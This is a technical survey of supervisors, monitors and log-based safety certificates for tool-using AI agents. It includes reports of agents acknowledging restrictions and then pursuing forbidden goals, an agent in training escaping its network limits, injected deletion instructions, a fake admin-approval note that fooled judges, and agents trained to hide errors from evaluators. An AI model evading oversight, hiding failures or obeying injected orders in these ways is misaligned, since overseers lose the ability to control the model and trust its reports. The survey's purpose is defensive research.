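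The supervisor even has to block the reviewer's approval, so that the agent never holds an approval it can't use. Gu and Zhu's calculation allows this because it treats reviews and test judgements as controllable. If they are uncontrollable, as they would be in practice, a task under review might be approved and then get stuck. The computation therefore removes the review stage and every earlier stage that leads to it, back to the beginning. Only six finished states remain, and no supervisor can both prevent a release during a freeze and always leave the task a way to finish. A step for withdrawing an approved release would let these tasks end, but it still wouldn't allow any deployment.

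Gu and Zhu solve the problem by splitting the rollout into two phases. The infrastructure first puts the new version in a staging area, which the supervisor can't prevent once the rollout has started. A separate command, which the supervisor can refuse, then publishes it. If an incident occurs during the rollout, the release waits in staging until the freeze ends. The revised model has 32 states, and the computation removes only the two forbidden ones. The result is the same when reviews and test judgements are uncontrollable.

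| Rollout | What the supervisor can refuse after the start | Reachable states | States reached under the supervisor | Can a release go live? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase | Completion (unrealistic) | 30 | 28 | Yes |
| One phase | Nothing that prevents completion | 30 | 20 | No |
| Two phases | Publication | 32 | 30 | Yes |

The two one-phase rows describe the same net and differ only in whether completion counts as controllable. A designer who wrongly treats completion as controllable can produce a valid proof about a supervisor that cannot be built.

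The one-phase net includes a command that aborts a rollout during a freeze. The command doesn't make the rollout safe, because the supervisor can only permit it, and the rollout may finish before the agent uses it. Tong and Cai study supervisors that never refuse events and act only by forcing certain ones, which then happen before any others, including uncontrollable ones. A supervisor that could force an abort as soon as an incident occurred would make the one-phase rollout safe, but only if the abort takes effect before the rollout can finish.

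### From the net to the running system

The safety proof covers every possible sequence of proposals and outside events in the net, so it doesn't depend on probabilities estimated from logs. Gu and Zhu prove that it also applies to the running system if four assumptions hold, and they show how the system can become unsafe if any one of them fails:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The net's initial state matches the real one | The net starts with an approval that nobody gave |
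| Each step in the net matches what really happens | The harness treats a call that deletes the live database as one that deletes the staging database |
| Every unsafe condition is forbidden in the net | The designers left leaked credentials off the list of forbidden states |
| No consequential action or outside event bypasses the net | The agent calls the deployment service from a command line, or an incident occurs and the net never registers it |

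Engineers can prevent the agent from bypassing the net by confining it to a sandbox and withholding the passwords it would need. Outside events are harder to handle because the harness can detect an incident only if something reports it. The harness can halt when a report doesn't fit the net's current state, but a late incident report usually fits, so it doesn't trigger a halt. Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness check the current freeze status at its source before admitting a release.

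Even that isn't enough if a freeze can begin between the check and the publication. Gu and Zhu therefore require an admitted action and the net's update to take effect together, with no outside event in between. A remote deployment service would probably have to check for a freeze itself as it publishes, much as a guarded write checks that a record hasn't changed.

### Refusing least and hindering least

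A language-model agent receives a refusal as an error message and may try again, and each attempt requires another call to the model. So the supervisor that refuses as little as possible in each state may not be the one that hinders the agent least.

Gu and Zhu give an example in which an agent can reach its goal directly or through a room. The room is safe, but the agent can take an unsafe action there. Suppose the agent proposes entering the room with probability $a$ and, once inside, proposes the unsafe action with probability $b$. The most permissive supervisor lets it in and then refuses the unsafe action until the agent proposes leaving. A stricter one refuses to let it in at all. The expected numbers of refusals are

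$$\text{most permissive: } \frac{ab}{1-b}, \qquad \text{stricter: } \frac{a}{1-a}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.99$, this comes to 49.5 refusals for the most permissive supervisor and 1 for the stricter one. If the agent is limited to 20 calls, it runs out about 41% of the time under the most permissive supervisor and about once in a million runs under the stricter one.

The same thing can happen in the release process. Suppose a malicious instruction hidden in the agent's input makes it request deployment too early, but only when the tests have run and the scan hasn't. If the probability of this is above 43/60 (about 72%), a supervisor that requires the scan to come first hinders the agent less than the most permissive supervisor does. At a probability of 90%, the early requests cause an average of 4.4 extra refusals under the most permissive supervisor and 1.2 under the stricter one.

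Choosing the stricter supervisor requires an estimate of how the agent behaves. Gu and Zhu assume that refusing a proposal doesn't change how likely the agent is to make it again, which may not be true of a language model. A wrong estimate can't make the system unsafe, because the stricter supervisor only removes permissions, but it can greatly increase the number of calls. If the true values are $a = 0.99$ and $b = 0.01$, the average number of calls is 100 under the supervisor that refuses entry to the room and 2 under the most permissive one.

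### Refusals and instructions

An agent's model may not follow a line in its prompt such as "never deploy without approval", and an attacker's text can end up in the same context window. A supervisor outside the model blocks an unapproved rollout however the agent words the request.

Gu and Zhu compared ways of protecting the release process in 10,000 simulated runs for each setting. The agent was a script that sometimes acted too early by mistake and followed an injected order to deploy with a probability that they varied from 0 to 50%. With no protection and no injected orders, about 15% of runs still ended in an unauthorised deployment because the agent acted too early. A classifier that caught 70% or 90% of injected orders did no better in this case, since it didn't block the agent's mistakes. With the net controlling the process, no run had an unauthorised deployment and every task finished.

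That record is perfect because the net's rules don't let a rollout start without an approval. The script also carried on after every refusal, which a language model might not do. The injected orders tested only the net's own conditions and never triggered the supervisor's freeze rule. An order to publish a staged release during a freeze would have tested that rule, since the net has the marks for that action and only the supervisor refuses it.

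Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, measured how real language-model agents respond to restrictions in their instructions. Their benchmark, ControlBench, has 900 tasks in six categories, including attempts to run unauthorised commands and to evade monitoring. Each task gives the agent a goal and a condition that conflicts with it, such as a permission limit or a stop signal. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and could use files, a command line and the web. The benchmark counted an agent as failing to yield if it completed the forbidden behaviour or made material progress towards it.

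The failure rate was 0.63 for the basic agent, 0.58 with add-on safety skills meant to help it recognise and avoid unsafe operations, and 0.59 when a program chose its skills. In tasks about gathering information on internal systems, the rates were 0.93, 0.90 and 0.91. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the forbidden goal by another route.

The added skills left most of the failures in place. The results don't measure how much an enforced refusal would help, because none of the three set-ups had a gate that the agent couldn't get around. A gate on tool calls would also miss some failures, since an agent could fail just by writing usable instructions for the forbidden goal.

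Even the small improvement is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute it to the skills, but the basic agent had 900 seconds per session and up to eight retries, while the other two had 600 seconds and five retries. With less time, those two may have had fewer chances to fail. The rate of 0.63 also doesn't indicate how often agents ignore restrictions in ordinary work, because the tasks came from jailbreak techniques (ways of wording requests to get round a model's safety training) and human reviewers selected tasks with a real conflict.

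### How long it takes to stop

The theory assumes that a refusal takes effect at once. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping model jobs across the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every job has an identifier, and the model-serving software checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. The delay comes from a cache that helps the system handle the large number of requests, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. The check is in the model-serving software because researchers often change the code of their own experiments. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request.

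If the supervisor can only halt the job, the agent's actions during those 35 seconds are uncontrollable events. Step 2 of the computation would therefore remove any state from which the agent could do forbidden harm within 35 seconds. Halting the model also doesn't cancel commands it has already sent, so a one-phase rollout would still go live.

Other restrictions can limit the agent's actions in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's most advanced models in sandboxes with no live internet access.

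The decision to stop can take much longer than the stop itself. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes an incident from September 2026, in which an agent in training got past its network restrictions and sent queries to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case three minutes later. But the automatic stop didn't work as expected and there was confusion about whether to end the run, so the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand. A supervisor that checks each action doesn't need anyone to make this decision in the moment, because its designers have already decided which actions to refuse.

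## A file-system agent: bounding the risk of irreversible harm from logs

The release supervisor relied on a model, written by hand by engineers, in which every event was either possible or impossible. Many companies have no such model of their agents' environment, but they have logs. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) shows how to compute from logs an upper limit on the probability that an agent does irreversible harm during a task. The limit holds for every agent that works behind the same supervisor, so a company can replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

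### From a transcript to four facts

Their main example is a simulated file system in which an agent has to make an authorised change to production files. The agent can read, write, delete, send, change access rights with chmod, or halt, which hands the task to a person. It can do harm in two ways. It may use chmod to get into production before it has confirmation and then write or delete there, or it may delete something elsewhere and then send.

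A language model's next call can depend on its whole transcript, which has no fixed length. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with four true-or-false facts: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation, and whether it has made a destructive call. A short list of facts that stands in for the full state is called an abstraction, and the values of the facts at step $t$ are the abstract state $s_t$. The method then needs four assumptions:

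- Once we know the current facts and the action, the rest of the transcript adds no information about what the facts will be next. This is the Markov property. It lets us write $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, whatever happened earlier.
- Harm is permanent, so a system that enters an unsafe state stays there.
- The agent can halt from any state that isn't already unsafe, and halting is safe.
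- The probabilities $P$ don't depend on which agent makes the call.

The last assumption is reasonable for a file system, which carries out a deletion the same way whoever requests it. But the action or the facts must include every argument that matters, such as the path of the deleted file. The assumption fails if the environment adapts to the agent, for example if a reviewer starts approving everything from an agent with a good record.

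The result is reusable because it separates the environment from the agent. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also turns logs into true-or-false facts and transition probabilities, but its model combines the environment and the agent. In one example, a household robot is in the kitchen with the stove off, and the stove is on at the next step in 31 of 184 recorded cases. That 17% is how often this robot turns on the stove, so a different robot would need a new estimate. Baheri and Wei would estimate only what happens when a robot presses the switch.

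### The worst agent and the worst environment

The supervisor is a table that lists the permitted actions $D(s)$ for each abstract state, always including halt. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest probability with which any agent behind this supervisor could cause harm within $k$ more steps from $s$. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after a halt. In all other states $V_0(s) = 0$, and

$$V_k(s)=\max_{a\in D(s)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s')$$

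The worst agent always takes the permitted action with the highest chance of eventual harm. An agent that remembers its whole transcript can't make harm any more likely, because the facts already contain everything that affects the outcome.

The probabilities $P$ are unknown, and logged frequencies are a poor substitute because an outcome that never occurred gets a probability of zero. Baheri and Wei therefore consider every distribution close to the logged frequencies. They measure the distance between two distributions by adding up the differences in probability over all outcomes, and allow distances up to

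$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^{m}-2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of records used for one action in one state, and $m$ is the number of outcomes that engineers list as possible. $R$ is the number of state-action pairs with more than one possible outcome. $\delta$ is the accepted probability that, for at least one pair, the true distribution is further away than this.

Suppose an action can either do nothing or cause harm, and the log contains 1,000 uses without any harm. With $m=2$, $R=200$ and $\delta=0.05$,

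$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1000}\ln\frac{2\times 200}{0.05}}\approx 0.134$$

Raising the probability of harm by some amount lowers the probability of the other outcome by the same amount, so the increase can be at most half the allowed distance. The true probability of harm could therefore be as high as 6.7%. An agent that repeats the action ten times could then have about a 50% chance of causing harm. Certifying a risk below 5% over ten steps would require a log of about 172,000 harmless uses.

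The formula's limit is especially conservative for rare events. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a different interval, which would put the limit for this row at about 0.9% with the same confidence. The paper also points out that no number of records can prove an outcome impossible, so engineers have to supply the list of possible outcomes. Extra outcomes on the list only make the result more conservative, but a missing outcome invalidates it.

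The usual statistical formulas also don't apply to a working agent's logs if the number of records depends on the outcomes they contain, as it does when the agent stops using a tool after it fails. Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by fixing $n$ for each pair before they look at the log and using exactly the first $n$ records. If a pair has fewer than $n$ records, they allow any distribution over its listed outcomes, so an untried action counts as harmful if harm is one of those outcomes.

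Let $C(s,a)$ be the set of distributions that remain for a given state and action. The computation now takes the worst case over these as well:

$$\bar V_k(s)=\max_{a\in D(s)}\ \max_{q\in C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

For a task of $T$ steps that starts in $s_0$, suppose that $\bar V_T(s_0)\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the company's risk budget. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the collection of the logs,

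$$\Pr[\text{harm within } T \text{ steps}]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every agent behind the supervisor}$$

The budget applies to each task, so an agent that used the full 5% every time would almost certainly do harm within 100 tasks.

To find a supervisor, a program starts by permitting everything, then forbids one action in one state at a time until the certified risk is within the budget. It favors removals that lower the risk a lot and hardly affect a normal agent, and it tries to keep the goal reachable. It always finds an answer, since a supervisor that permits only halting has no risk, but the answer may not be the least restrictive one. The same logs can be used to choose the supervisor and to certify it, because the sets $C(s,a)$ don't depend on which actions the supervisor permits.

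### Testing the limit where the true risk is known

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid, where they could calculate the true risk. The agent has 16 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite corner. The nine cells in the middle are unsafe, and a move slips with probability 0.16. Without a supervisor, the worst agent is almost certain to end up in an unsafe cell.

They drew 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes and built a new supervisor from each set, with a budget of 10%. The true worst-case risk never exceeded the certified limit or the budget:

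| Logged episodes | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The true risk is higher with more data because the program then doesn't need to forbid as much. Even with 12,000 episodes, the certified risk was nine times the true risk, and this overestimate restricts the agent. In one such case, the supervisor forbade half of all state-action pairs, but it would have forbidden only a quarter if the method could have used every record instead of the first $n$.

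### Five supervisors for the file system

For the file system, Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never took either route to harm. They built five kinds of supervisor from these logs, with a budget of 5%, and tested each against an adversary that tried to cause harm within ten calls. The results are averages over 200 repetitions:

| Supervisor | Certified risk | Harm by the adversary | State-action pairs forbidden |
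|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the logged frequencies | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The supervisor that treated the frequencies in the logs as the true probabilities certified zero risk because the logs contained no harm, but the adversary then caused harm in every repetition. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in simulated games, where supervisors built on estimated frequencies often missed their safety target when data were limited.

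A competent agent completed the task 99% of the time under all five supervisors, even the one that forbade 80.2% of the pairs. That supervisor would hinder the agent on any task that required something unusual.

Baheri and Wei's supervisor forbade about 4 of the 96 pairs. With 4,000 records per pair, a permitted action that could lead directly to harm would have a possible risk of around 3%. The certified risk rounds to zero, which suggests that the supervisor blocked every listed route to harm. If so, its success depended more on the engineers' lists of possible outcomes than on the logged frequencies, and the grid is the better test of the statistics.

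### Seven agents behind one supervisor

They then put three sizes of Qwen2.5, each at two randomness settings, behind the same supervisor, unchanged. The scripted agent was the seventh controller. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of them, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the supervisor refused a call, the model could try again, but the fourth refusal in a row ended the episode.

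None of the seven did any harm in a total of 1,050 episodes. This puts each agent's rate of harm below 2%, and the average rate below 0.29%, with 95% confidence. The table shows the scripted agent and the three models at the setting without randomness:

| Agent | Harm without supervisor | Success without supervisor | Success with supervisor | Refusals per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
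| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |

The largest model did harm only when attacked, in 31 of the 39 cases. The supervisor prevented this by blocking only the injected deletions. The middle model tended to change access rights before it had confirmation. When the supervisor refused the change, the model often went back to get confirmation, and so succeeded far more often. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which simple checks on tool arguments and the database raised task success by blocking changes that would have made the task unrecoverable. The smallest model always began with the forbidden command and never got any further.

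The models are small, but the guarantee doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. The interface is a more serious limitation. The models replied with only the name of one tool, whereas a real agent can write any command. Engineers would have to sort those commands into a finite number of types, and a capable agent might find one they had sorted wrongly.

### Do the facts capture the state?

The guarantee also fails if the chosen facts leave out something that affects the outcome. Suppose the engineers had forgotten to record whether the agent has confirmation. Agents with and without confirmation would then be in the same abstract state, although changing access rights is part of the task with confirmation and a step towards harm without it.

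Baheri and Wei looked for such omissions in the logs. If the facts are sufficient, the next state should depend only on the current state and the action. For each state-action pair with enough records, they checked whether the outcome varied with the previous state. None of the 160 pairs tested on the grid failed, nor did any of the 15 in the file system. When they deleted the confirmation fact, 4 of 7 pairs failed.

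The test can therefore show that a list of facts is inadequate, but not that it is adequate. It covers only actions that appear in the logs, and the scripted agent never took the routes to harm, so the most dangerous actions went untested. It also checks only one step back, and if the outcome depends on something that happened ten steps earlier, the previous state may not reflect it.

Looking further back takes more data. When Baheri and Wei also included the previous action, the grid had no pairs left with enough records to test. In the file system without the confirmation fact, the number of failures fell from 4 to 2. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) offers a more general test of the Markov property, but this test, too, can only find evidence against the property.

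Small violations don't necessarily invalidate the guarantee. If the outcome probabilities for the same facts and action differ by a distance of at most $\eta$ between any two histories, the certified risk rises by at most $T\eta/2$. The largest difference measured in the file system was 0.084, which is no more than chance would produce. But if $\eta$ were that large, the certified risk could rise by up to 42 percentage points over ten steps. To limit the increase to one point, the engineers would need to know that $\eta$ is at most 0.002, and these logs are far too small to show that.

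A program can also extract the states from logs, as *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) does to predict an agent's next step or whether it will fail. But these states are based on what agents have done, so they may leave out a distinction that matters only in a sequence of actions no agent has taken.

### Which rules a supervisor can enforce

Baheri and Wei's supervisor enforces one kind of rule, which is to stay out of certain states. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a supervisor can enforce at all. The example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules:

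- It must not email private data to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
- It must not pay any recipient more than a fixed amount per day.
- It must send nothing after the user has revoked its access.

To enforce a rule in Ray's sense, a supervisor must stop every violation and never interfere with an agent that complies. Ray proves that a supervisor can do this only for safety properties, which are rules whose violations always show after finitely many actions and cannot be undone by anything that happens later. The supervisor must also be able to recognise the point of violation from what it remembers and the facts it can check. If it can, it only has to refuse the action that would cause the violation.

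The daily limit qualifies, because the supervisor can keep a running total for each recipient and refuse any payment that would exceed the limit. For revoked access, it needs to remember only one fact. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterised the rules that a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that these include access rules based on a user's history. Ray extends this to actions that carry unlimited data, such as amounts and names, and that nobody can undo.

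"Every payment is later confirmed" is not a safety property. A confirmation may still come however long a payment has gone unconfirmed, so a violation can't be detected at any particular point. When the assistant proposes a payment, the supervisor has to decide without knowing whether a confirmation will follow. Refusing may interfere with an assistant that would have complied, but if the supervisor permits the payment, the money is spent and the confirmation may never come.

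The proof for other rules of this kind works the same way. If a rule isn't a safety property, it forbids some infinite sequence of actions whose every finite beginning could still continue into a permitted sequence. The supervisor must allow each step because the agent might be complying, so it allows the whole forbidden sequence.

A monitor could enforce the rule if it could hold a payment until the confirmation arrived. A supervisor that must decide at once can't enforce it, but a payment service that holds money before settling it could provide the delay, as the staging area did for software releases. The company could also require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property.

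Even with a deadline, the supervisor can't guarantee that the assistant will confirm the payment. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues turn rules of the form "respond within $K$ steps" into safety properties by adding a countdown that ends in a violation. If the countdown counts the assistant's actions, the supervisor can refuse everything except the confirmation once one action is left. But the assistant may then do nothing, leaving the payment unconfirmed. If the countdown follows a clock, the supervisor can't stop it from running out.

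A reviewer who reads the log afterwards has an easier task. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), the system treats a required response as pending while the agent works and records a failure if the session ends without it.

Letting the supervisor replace actions doesn't allow it to enforce more rules, but it can make enforcement less disruptive. For instance, *LEANGUARD* (2026) looks for a small edit to a refused call that preserves the user's intention, and proves that the edited call is permitted.

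A supervisor can enforce some rules that are hard to check in advance. If rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can always tell whether a set of rules would ever forbid anything. Rules for spending limits and revoked access avoid this problem because their counters only go up and the supervisor compares them only with fixed numbers. Checking these rules is no harder than planning in the language of facts and actions used for the corridor.

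### When a judge has to decide what is private

The rule about private data is a safety property, but no exact test can determine whether a text is private. The supervisor therefore has to rely on a judge, usually another language model, which sometimes misses a violation and sometimes flags a harmless email. A stricter judge misses fewer violations but flags more harmless emails. Ray shows that a given amount of information allows a best possible trade-off between these errors, and that combining judges that use the same information cannot improve on it. Even a judge that misses only 5% of violations will let through at least one of 20 independent attempts 64% of the time.

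Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary requests and 35 violations, which were attackers' goals, from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack. To certify a miss rate of at most 5%, the method sets the judge's threshold using known violations, and it needs at least 19 of them to permit anything. Setting aside half of the 35 violations for testing left fewer than 19, so every judge blocked everything. With the limit raised to 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. More examples of violations would help with the certificate but would not fix the judge's underlying errors.

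Turning each judgement into a yes or no also discards information. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent about to send a summary of two messages. A classifier gives a 45% probability that the first message is confidential and a 25% probability that the second is. A supervisor that checks each message separately against a 50% threshold permits the call. But the probability that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they aren't. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper limit on this combined probability that holds however the errors are related, and compare that limit with the threshold.

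Their limit assumes that an attacker can't affect how often the classifier errs, but Ray found that attackers sometimes can. Adding a short note saying that an administrator had approved the action to the text the judge sees raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. The note wouldn't affect the daily limit or revoked access, because the supervisor checks those without a judge. Baheri and Wei's certificate also assumes that its facts are exact, so if one of them were "this file contains private data", the certificate wouldn't cover a judge's mistakes about it.

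### What logs without a supervisor leave out

A company cannot always use its existing logs to predict how an agent would behave with a supervisor, as an example from Ray shows. Two assistants each propose an action that may be a violation and, if nobody stops them, do nothing wrong afterwards. If a supervisor blocks the action, one stops, while the other proposes something new that may also be a violation. Their logs without a supervisor are identical, so no analysis of those logs can show how many more actions the supervisor would have to block.

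Ray ran an agent under attack through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a supervisor, and again with each of two supervisors. Attacks succeeded 45 times without a supervisor, 30 times with a lenient one that blocked 12% of calls, and 4 times with a strict one that blocked 78%.

In a separate run of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict supervisor, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient supervisor, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking a call sometimes leads the agent into a different attack. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since two runs of the same episodes without a supervisor had 45 and 38 successful attacks.

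This problem doesn't affect Baheri and Wei's limit on harm. They use logs only to estimate how the environment responds to each action, and they assume that the agent reacts to a refusal in the worst possible way. But they can't use old logs to predict how useful an agent will be behind the supervisor. No one could have predicted from the scripted agent's logs that refusals would raise the middle-sized model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. In Ray's experiment, the strict supervisor instead cut the agent's success rate from 26% to 16% on one group of 560 office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a supervisor.

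## An installation judged by its log: when failures leave no trace

Baheri and Wei's supervisor limits in advance how much harm an agent can do. It doesn't establish whether the agent has done its job, and the people who judge that often see only a log. Suppose an agent has to install a program on a server, and the installation succeeds in one run and fails in another. In the failed run, the agent has added an option that discards error messages, so both logs read "start" and then "done".

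### Every state that fits the log

The server has four states: ready, running, installed and failed. The event "start" takes it from ready to running. It then moves to installed or failed, and neither move produces a log entry. In both cases the script writes "done" and repeats it every minute. The log is a projection $P$, which keeps the logged events in order and deletes the rest.

In this branch of control theory, an observer is a program that tracks every state consistent with the log. With each new line, it updates this set as an agent updates its belief state, dropping the states that don't fit. It then adds every state reachable from the updated set through unlogged events.

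| Log so far | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Empty | Ready |
| "start" | Running, installed, failed |
| "start", "done" | Installed, failed |
| "start", then any number of "done" lines | Installed, failed |

Two histories with the same log always give the same set, so a reader needs information from outside the log to rule out more than the observer does. However, as with belief states, there can be exponentially many sets.

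### When every failure comes to light

Meera Sampath and four colleagues introduced diagnosability in 1995. A system is diagnosable if every failure becomes certain within a bounded number of later events. In symbols, there must be a number $D$ such that, for every run $s$ that ends in a failure, every continuation $t$ of at least $D$ events and every possible run $w$,

$$P(w) = P(st)\ \Rightarrow\ w \text{ contains a failure}$$

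The installation isn't diagnosable, because the script can write "done" a thousand times after a hidden failure, and a successful run could have produced the same thousand lines.

Some of these failures become diagnosable if the script runs one more command after the first "done", to print the program's version number. The log then records either the number or "command not found". This shrinks the observer's set of possible states to either "installed" or "failed", so any failure the check catches is certain within two events. Like the ledger query, the check is a distinguishing experiment. It must run every time, and if an older version was already on the server, the reader has to confirm that the number is the new one. A program that reports the right version but crashes on first use would still pass.

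A supervisor can achieve the same thing without a check. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who knows which actions a supervisor blocks can rule out more histories. Suppose every failure prints an error message unless a command discards it. If the supervisor blocks all such commands, someone who knows this can infer from "done" without an error that the installation succeeded.

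The bound $D$ matters too. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives an example of a system in which every error eventually shows, but with no upper limit on the delay. A failed installation would behave this way if it showed only when somebody first opened the program, and nobody knew when that would be. Another of Bollig's examples is diagnosable only because the observer sees a blank at each step where nothing visible happens. Real logs often omit these steps, but timestamps can preserve some of the same information. If a successful installation takes ten minutes and a failed one takes two seconds, the time between "start" and "done" reveals the failure.

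### When no failure ever does

Opacity is the property that an observer can never be sure a secret state was entered. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors*, define it for the present state. Let $E(P(s))$ be the observer's set after a run $s$. The system is opaque if, for every possible run,

$$E(P(s)) \not\subseteq X_{\text{secret}}$$

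If "failed" is the secret, the installation without a version check is opaque, because no set in the table contains only "failed". Engineers usually want opacity to protect information, such as the fact that someone opened a confidential file, but an agent that hides its errors keeps its failures secret in the same way.

Diagnosability requires every failure to show in the log, and opacity requires that none does, so a system can be neither. If the agent discards error messages in some runs but not in others, a reader will be certain of some failures and never find out about others.

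This difference also makes opacity harder to test than diagnosability. To show that a system isn't diagnosable, we only need to find one failed run and one clean run whose logs match for as long as we like. A program can search for them by running two copies of the system side by side and keeping their logs equal. With $n$ states there are only $n^2$ pairs, so the test takes polynomial time. In the installation, the search soon finds the pair "installed" and "failed", from which both copies can log "done" forever.

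Opacity requires every secret run to have an innocent run with the same log. Different secret runs may need different innocent runs, so the test has to track sets of states, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. Bollig's proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a given pattern-matching machine accepts every word. It constructs a system that either enters the secret state and then writes any word, or stays out of that state and writes only words the machine accepts. This system is opaque exactly when the machine accepts every word.

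According to *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017), testing opacity becomes EXPSPACE-complete when the system is described as several interacting modules, as most software is. An overseer needs to test diagnosability, which takes less computation than testing opacity, the property that matters to someone protecting a secret. The diagnosability test runs in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can be enormous for a real server.

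### Training an agent on how its log looks

The problem gets worse if developers train the agent on the evaluator's judgements of the log. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of runs, a program infers from their choices how much they value each run, and training makes the agent more likely to produce runs with a high inferred value. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people see only part of each run.

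Let $G(\vec s)$ be the true value to the evaluator of a sequence of states $\vec s$. The evaluator sees only a log $\vec o$ and assigns a probability $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ to each sequence that might lie behind it. These beliefs add probabilities to the observer's set, and they need not be accurate. To the evaluator the log is worth the average

$$(BG)(\vec o) = \sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s\mid\vec o)\,G(\vec s)$$

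and the evaluator prefers log $\vec o$ to log $\vec o'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[(BG)(\vec o) - (BG)(\vec o')]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better-looking log. Ordinary training ignores the difference between a run and its log. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore favours the agent whose runs look best on average, which may not be the agent whose runs are best.

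In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA attempt loses 5 points if the agent logs the error and, in the version below, 6 if it hides the error. When the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA and hidden the failure. The table gives average values for two combinations of CUDA's chance of installing successfully and the evaluator's suspicion, which is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure.

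| After the drivers, the agent | True value (chance 50%, suspicion 50%) | Apparent value | True value (chance 10%, suspicion 90%) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case the agent should try openly, but hiding errors looks better to the evaluator unless its suspicion exceeds 83%. In the second case installing CUDA will almost certainly fail, so the agent should stop. But stopping now looks like a hidden failure, so the agent tries openly anyway. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated evaluator's choices, the agents' behavior matched the predictions in the table. Making the evaluator more suspicious therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem.

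### Two ways to look too good

Lang and colleagues name each of these outcomes. They measure how much an evaluator overestimates an agent's runs on average, $\bar E^+$, and how much it underestimates them, $\bar E^-$. An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if the evaluator overestimates it more than the best possible agent and it also looks better than that agent. It shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underestimates it less than the best possible agent and it actually performs worse. An overjustifying agent gives up too much performance to make a good impression, like a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done. Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions, so one can apply both without settling what the agent believes or wants.

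They prove that if the log depends only on the states, and training prefers a truly inferior agent to the best one, the preferred agent must show at least one of the two. The proof is short. If $J$ is an agent's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent one, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

The preferred agent has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best agent, so its $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must be higher. This requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

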